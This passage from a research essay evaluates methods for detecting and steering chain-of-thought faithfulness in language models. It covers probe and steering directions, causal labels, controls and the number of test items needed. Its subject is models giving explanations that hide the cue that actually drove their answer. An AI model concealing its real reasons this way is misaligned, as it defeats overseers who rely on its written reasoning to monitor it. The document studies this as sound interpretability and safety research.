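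Sadeghi and Becker built such families for truthful answers and for positive sentiment in three models with 8 to 12 billion parameters. They set the strength of each direction so that all of them changed the model's predictions on ordinary, unrelated sentences by the same amount. This kept a direction from appearing to steer better just because it disturbed the model more. In all six combinations of model and concept, the best direction for steering was closer to the difference of means than the best direction for reading was. The best probes had AUROCs of 0.96 to 0.98, while the difference of means scored 0.60 to 0.89. For truthfulness, the best probe had 21% to 64% of the steering effect of the difference of means, but for sentiment it steered about as well.

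The two uses also differed when the researchers carried directions from one model to another. Probes kept 81% to 91% of their above-chance AUROC. The difference of means kept 44% to 93% of its steering effect, a smaller share than the probe in 11 of 12 cases. This is transfer between models rather than tasks, and neither concept is faithfulness. But there is a similar gap in Nguyen and colleagues' data. In Gemma-3 12B, a probe trained on all three question sets scored only 0.58, yet the pooled vector at the same layer raised acknowledgment by 0.15.

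A fair test would build a probe for reading and a difference of means for steering from the same training examples, and require both to transfer. A direction that passes only the reading test may not affect what the model writes, and one that passes only the steering test may just make the model talk about professors.

### What detection has to show

Researchers should fix the direction, layer, sign and threshold before they see any examples from the new task, because choosing any of them afterwards can make noise look like transfer. They should also decide in advance what counts as success. For example, Sadeghi and Becker required an intermediate direction to steer at least 10% better than the difference of means, and they reported a failure when the best gain for truthfulness was 9.6%. Researchers should report AUROC as well as the verdicts at the fixed threshold.

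The detector then has to beat simple alternatives, such as flagging every explanation, flagging wrong answers or counting words. The hardest baseline to beat is a language model that reads only the text. Activations are worth probing because they may contain information that the explanation leaves out. If the detector does no better than the text-only model, there is no evidence that it has found such information.

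The detector also has to work on balanced data. Within each combination of correctness, verdict and length, the new task should have equal numbers of faithful and unfaithful explanations, so that a detector relying only on those three features would have an AUROC of 0.5. Ethical dilemmas have no answer key, so researchers would balance them for verdict and length only.

Finally, the direction shouldn't respond to properties unrelated to honesty. Researchers can test this with pairs of texts that differ in sentiment, formatting or obedience to an instruction. The direction should score close to 0.5 on each. This check is worth doing even when the main results look good, because some lie detectors that seemed to transfer well failed badly on formatting.

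### What steering has to show

A convincing test would have to show that steering reduces hidden cue use without increasing overall cue use. The usual rate is the share of cue-following traces that hide the cue, and it can fall just because more traces follow the cue openly. Suppose 40 of 100 traces follow the cue and 20 of those hide it, for a rate of 50%. If steering makes 20 more traces follow the cue openly, the rate falls to 33%, even though the same 20 still hide it and 60 answers now depend on the cue instead of 40.

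Counting hidden cue uses per 100 traces avoids this problem. By that measure, Nguyen and colleagues cut hidden cue use on MMLU from about 10 to 2 per 100 in Gemma-3 12B, while overall cue use rose slightly, from 32% to 35%. That is a good result, but it doesn't show transfer to another task because the vector also came from MMLU.

The faithfulness vector should have a larger effect than random and unrelated vectors. Sadeghi and Becker steered three models toward "unknown" on factual questions and looked at wrong answers that the model sometimes got right when it tried again. Steering corrected 11%, 3% and 3% of these, depending on the model, while a random direction with the same side effect corrected 6%, 6% and 9%. Without that control, a reader could take the 11% as evidence that the model had recovered facts it knew. The same steering did outperform the random direction on another measure.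 It made the models decline to answer in 18% to 44% more of the cases where they had been wrong and unsure, compared with 1% to 9% for the random direction.

Random vectors are a fairly easy control to beat, since most of them point in directions along which the activations hardly vary. A harder control is to shuffle the faithfulness labels among the training examples and recompute the difference of means. This vector follows the natural variation in the activations but contains no systematic information about faithfulness. Researchers should match the controls to the faithfulness direction on side effects as well as length, though equal side effects on ordinary sentences don't guarantee equal disruption on the task.

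Removing the direction should also impair the behavior. With v scaled to length 1, removal is

h → h − (h · v)v

If the model normally uses this direction when it discloses a cue, removing the direction should make it hide more cues. If adding the direction works but removing it has no effect, adding it may act through a mechanism the model doesn't normally use. Other directions could also compensate for the one removed. Ying and colleagues found information about truth along several perpendicular directions, so researchers should remove more than one before concluding that the model doesn't need them. Removing random directions is the natural comparison.

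### Labels based on causes

Labeling explanations by whether they mention the cue gives the wrong label whenever the cue had no effect and the explanation accurately omits it. This may be common, since Gemma-3 12B chose the cued option in only 32% of its MMLU traces before steering. Two recent measures are based on causes instead.

Jia, Benton and Easley (2026), in *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, ask whether information travels from the prompt P to the answer A through the chain of thought C. A faithful chain should be sufficient to predict the answer, complete enough that the prompt adds nothing further, and necessary, so that changing it changes the answer. One of their measures blocks the answer from attending to the prompt and compares the two answer distributions:

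direct effect = D(p(A | P, C) ‖ p(A | C))

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical. If a model gives "refuted" a probability of 0.9 normally and 0.3 with the prompt blocked, the direct effect is 0.9 ln(0.9/0.3) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.7) ≈ 0.79. Another measure is based on how sensitive the answer is to each token. It is the share of the total sensitivity that falls on the chain of thought.

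Jia and colleagues prefer the sensitivity measure, partly because the divergences are unreliable when the model is nearly certain of its answer. They checked their measures on two models, using cases where the model's answer had changed after a hint. Qwen3-8B acknowledged the hint in 89.4% of these cases and a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model in 54.3%. The sensitivity measures ranked the models in that order, while a divergence meant to capture necessity ranked them in reverse. This is weak validation, since a measure that ranked two models at random would be right half the time, and the ranking used as the standard comes from cue mention, the label that needs replacing.

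Chain length is another concern, because a longer chain would get a larger share of the total sensitivity even if every token were equally sensitive. After a 100-token question, a 300-token chain would get 75% of the total and a 900-token chain 90%, ignoring the answer tokens.

The more basic problem is that a chain of thought can determine the answer without showing where the answer came from. When Llama wrote a coherent algebra derivation that ended at the hinted answer, the derivation was enough to determine the answer and could pass all three of Jia and colleagues' requirements, even though the hint had produced it. Their measures are better suited to detecting answers that bypass the written reasoning.

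Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding*, use a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites an activation as a small number of active features from a large dictionary. They run the model once with a direct answer and once with a chain of thought, and find the features active in both runs at the point where it answers. They then subtract those shared features from the direct run and measure

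Δp = P(answer) − P(answer without the shared features)

A large drop means the shared features support the answer. In five models, subtracting the same number of random features, or features with the same combined size, had almost no effect. Counting shared features was a poor substitute for subtracting them, because an above-median overlap made an above-median causal effect only 8% more likely.

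But a shared feature could be the cue itself. If a feature representing the professor's opinion drove the answer in both runs, Δp would be high even if the chain of thought never mentioned the professor. Wang and colleagues found that some causally important shared features don't appear in the written reasoning. Their test also includes only questions on which both runs give the same answer. In Llama-3.1-8B, Δp can differ by 0.3 between neighboring layers.

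So neither measure is enough on its own to determine the label. A better approach would be to intervene on one possible cause and check whether the explanation gives that cause as a reason.

| | Explanation gives the cue as a reason | Explanation doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| The cue changed the answer | Faithful | Unfaithful |
| The cue had no effect | Unfaithful | Faithful |

These labels cover only what an explanation says about the cue, so an explanation labeled faithful could still be wrong about something else. Their main advantage is that, with equal numbers of examples in all four cells, a detector of cue mention would have an AUROC of 0.5, and so would a detector of cue influence. A direction could do better only by tracking whether mention and influence match. The bottom-left cell will be hard to fill, because models probably rarely credit a cue that had no effect.

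The two measures would still be useful alongside this label. For example, researchers could remove a single feature for the professor's opinion, instead of every shared feature, and compare its effect with the explanation.

### How the existing studies score

The table covers the three most relevant studies of transfer. "Same task only" means that the researchers tested the criterion without transfer.

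| Criterion | Nguyen and colleagues | Bhan and colleagues | Angdembay and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choices fixed before the new task | Mostly | Partly | Mostly |
| Detection beats simple and text-only baselines | Not reported | Unclear | Partly |
| Detection survives balancing | Not reported | Not reported | For correctness |
| Steering lowers hidden cue use without raising cue use | Same task only | Not tested | Not tested |
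| Random and unrelated vectors do less | Not reported | Not reported | Not tested |
| Removing the direction impairs the behavior | Not reported | Not reported | Not tested |
| No response to unrelated properties | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported |
| Labels based on causes | No | On the sorting tasks | Human judgment |

Nguyen and colleagues chose each vector's layer in the setting where they built it, which is right for a transfer test. However, all four GPQA cues use the same 448 questions, which they split separately for each cue. A vector built on one cue may therefore have been tested on another cue with some of the same questions used to build it.

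Angdembay and colleagues did the most to rule out correctness as an explanation. Their hint probe beat a question-only probe, but on Llama's wrong answers it did only about as well as GPT-4o-mini reading the text. Bhan and colleagues used a fixed rule for combining layers, but decided to emphasize the largest model after seeing the results. They also compared their steering results with those from hallucination and deception vectors, which are too closely related to honesty to serve as unrelated controls.

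### The missing experiment

Researchers could start with Gemma-3 12B and then repeat the experiment on a model from another family. They would build one direction each from cued exam questions, claims to fact-check and ethical dilemmas. Applying each direction to all three tasks would give three same-task results and six transfer results.

The reverse transfers matter because transfer can work better in one direction than the other, as it did between instructed and unprompted lies. They also help distinguish a good vector from a task on which most vectors work. If every vector works on claims and none works on dilemmas, success depends more on the task than on the vector.

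For each task, the researchers would also build a pooled direction from the other two tasks. Nguyen and colleagues tested their pooled vectors only in settings that had contributed examples to them, so the vectors' success doesn't show that pooling helps on a new task.

Cues should favor each answer equally often, and some should favor the right answer on exam questions that the model would otherwise get wrong. If the training cue is a professor's opinion, half of the test items should use a different kind of cue, such as metadata. A different judge should assess the explanations on the new tasks, with people checking a sample.

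Each item needs repeated runs, both with the cue and with an irrelevant sentence in its place. With ten runs of each kind, a rise in the cued answer from 20% to 80% of runs has a standard error of about 18 points, so the effect is clear. Smaller effects would need more runs, and researchers could leave ambiguous items out of the detection test.

A separate test set should contain no planted cues. For fact-checking, researchers could delete the evidence and see whether the model's verdict stays the same. If it does, an explanation that cites only the evidence is probably leaving out information the model learned in training. For ethical dilemmas, they could swap a detail such as the gender of the people involved and check whether the explanation accounts for any change in the model's answer.

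### How many items it needs

Nguyen and colleagues' result for the professor cue on GPQA came from 139 questions and had a 90% interval of ±0.09. The width of an interval shrinks with the square root of the sample size, so narrowing it to ±0.03 requires

n = 139 × (0.09 / 0.03)² ≈ 1,250

Based on the 22% of traces that gained a mention and the 16% that lost one, the test needs about 1,130 questions, so 1,250 leaves a little room. With an interval of ±0.03, a gain of 0.06 would be clearly different from zero, which it wasn't with 139 questions.

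Comparing a transferred vector with a random one doesn't require a larger sample, as long as the two steered runs disagree on no more than about 38% of traces. Both runs use the same questions, so the unsteered run cancels out of the comparison. The sample would have to grow if researchers measured hidden cue use only among traces that follow the cue. If 32% of traces followed it, as on MMLU, researchers would need about 3,900 questions to get 1,250 such traces.

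With 625 faithful and 625 unfaithful explanations, a detection AUROC near chance would have a 90% interval of about ±0.03. Testing correct and wrong verdicts separately would halve the number of explanations in each group and widen the interval to about ±0.04. Both intervals are narrow enough to distinguish an AUROC of 0.60 from chance.

Twenty vectors would be reasonable for the random control. A faithfulness vector that was no better than a random one would have a 1 in 21 chance, or just under 5%, of outperforming all 20. This control takes 25,000 extra responses per task, which is feasible for a model of this size.

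Dilemmas may be the scarcest material. The 1,360 that Clark used would cover the test set but leave only about 110 for building a direction, whereas Nguyen and colleagues used roughly 280 examples for a typical GPQA vector. MMLU's moral questions could supply some of the missing examples, although many of them are simpler.

### What the results would mean

A useful summary of detection is the share of above-chance performance that survives transfer:

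share kept = (AUROC of transferred probe − 0.5) / (AUROC of local probe − 0.5)

Sadeghi and Becker used this formula for transfer between models and counted 0.8 or more as strong and less than 0.5 as weak. These thresholds are round numbers, but researchers could also adopt them before testing transfer between tasks, along with a similar ratio for steering.

| Result on the balanced test sets | What it would favor |
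|---|---|
| Nearly all six transfers keep at least 0.8 for both reading and steering, and removing the direction impairs disclosure on every task | A general property |
| Some transfers work and others fail, or only the pooled directions work | A partly shared property |
| Local directions work, but transferred ones are at chance and steer no better than random vectors | No shared property that a single direction captures |
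| Local directions fail too | No conclusion about transfer |

The outcome in the last row is a real possibility, since steering did almost nothing in two of the three models Nguyen and colleagues tested. Results near a cutoff will be hard to classify. If a local probe scores 0.70 and a transferred one 0.66, the share kept is 0.8, but an error of 0.03 in the transferred score alone would change that share by 0.15.

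If a direction transferred to items with planted cues but failed on items without them, that would suggest it captures something narrower than faithfulness, probably a tendency to disclose suggestions in the prompt. It could help catch models that defer to a user or an expert, but it would not help when a verdict came from memory or a moral choice depended on someone's gender.
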